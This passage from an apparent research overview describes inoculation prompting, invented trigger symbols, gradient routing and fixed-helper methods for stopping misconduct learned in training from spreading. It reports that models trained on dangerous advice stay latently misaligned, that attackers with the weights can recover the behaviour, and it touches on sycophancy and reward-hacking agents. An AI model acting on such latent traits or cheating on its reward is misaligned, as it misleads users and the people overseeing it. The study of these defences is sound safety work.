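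One model was trained on dangerous sports advice. Typing the English inoculation prompt made it give misaligned answers 32 per cent of the time after training with a comparable method that used English, and 0.1 per cent of the time after training with the new method. None of 21 kinds of typed prompt brought back much dangerous advice about sports or finance. A new symbol was not enough without the pairs of answers, since typing the letter z restored the behaviour after one control experiment with an untrained symbol.

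The bad behaviour is still in the model, because restoring the symbol brings it back. Attackers with access to the weights also recovered much of it in two of the three models by using automated searches. The method did not prevent agreement with wrong answers or harassment, and one model lost some of the useful behaviour the researchers wanted to keep. Hiding the prompt therefore helps against ordinary users, but it does not stop a trait from appearing without any prompt.

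### Inoculation without language

The principle behind the spread of misconduct applies to any learner in which different behaviours share parameters, whether or not it uses language. However, the evidence comes almost entirely from language models, and the amount of spread differs widely even among them. Inoculation prompting is much less general because it requires a system that can connect an instruction with a behaviour. It would not work on an image classifier or a robot that takes no verbal input.

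These systems need another way to make the unwanted behaviour unsurprising during training. Wichers and colleagues mention earlier work that did this by steering the model towards the bad trait during training, so its parameters did not have to change in that direction. Africa and Holmes describe a similar method by Riché and colleagues, who replaced the prompt with a small set of extra parameters, fixed during training and removed afterwards. In one of Africa and Holmes's comparisons, these extra parameters made misconduct harder to trigger in two of three models but also erased the useful trait.

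The images of digits with a misleading bright pixel show how this could work in a classifier. Suppose there are ten digits, and the pixel indicates the correct digit in 90 per cent of the training images. At the start of training, the network gives each digit a probability of 10 per cent. The average push towards relying on the pixel is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the push towards relying on the digit's shape is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the network learns both.

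Engineers can now add the output of a fixed helper that looks only at the pixel and gives the digit the pixel indicates a probability of 90 per cent. The push towards trusting the pixel becomes 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The network still has a push of about 0.19 towards reading the digit, mostly from images in which the pixel is wrong. After training, engineers remove the helper. They can use this method with any architecture that produces probabilities, much as they can add a fixed potential to a network's estimate of future reward.

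The helper must leave something to learn. If the pixel were right in every training image and the helper gave the pixel's digit a probability of 99 per cent, the push towards reading the digit would fall to 0.01. Riché and Warncke describe the same problem with inoculation prompts that instruct the model to do everything the training answers do. Such a prompt may appear to prevent misconduct when it has prevented almost all learning.

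For an agent that learns by trial and error, leaving the helper on while it acts would make it cheat more, just as an inoculation prompt does. The counterpart of recontextualization would be to let the agent act without the helper and add the helper only when computing the update. Nobody has shown that this works for a robot or a game-playing agent, and it would have the same mismatch as recontextualization between how the agent acts and how it learns.

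In gradient routing, engineers flag the harmful examples, send the updates from them to a separate set of parameters, and delete those parameters before deployment. Africa and Holmes found that one version usually let through less of the bad behaviour than their invented symbols did, but it could also remove useful behaviour learned from the same examples. In a test on dangerous sports advice, one model added historical background, which was a desired habit, in 13 per cent of its answers with gradient routing and 89 per cent with the invented symbol.

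All these methods require designers to know enough about the misconduct in advance to describe it, build a helper that reproduces it, or flag examples of it. A vague description may be enough for a language model, because it already has a concept of cheating that covers tricks nobody has listed. A system without language has no such concept, so its designers would have to identify each shortcut. Once they can do that, they can often correct the reward or the training data directly.
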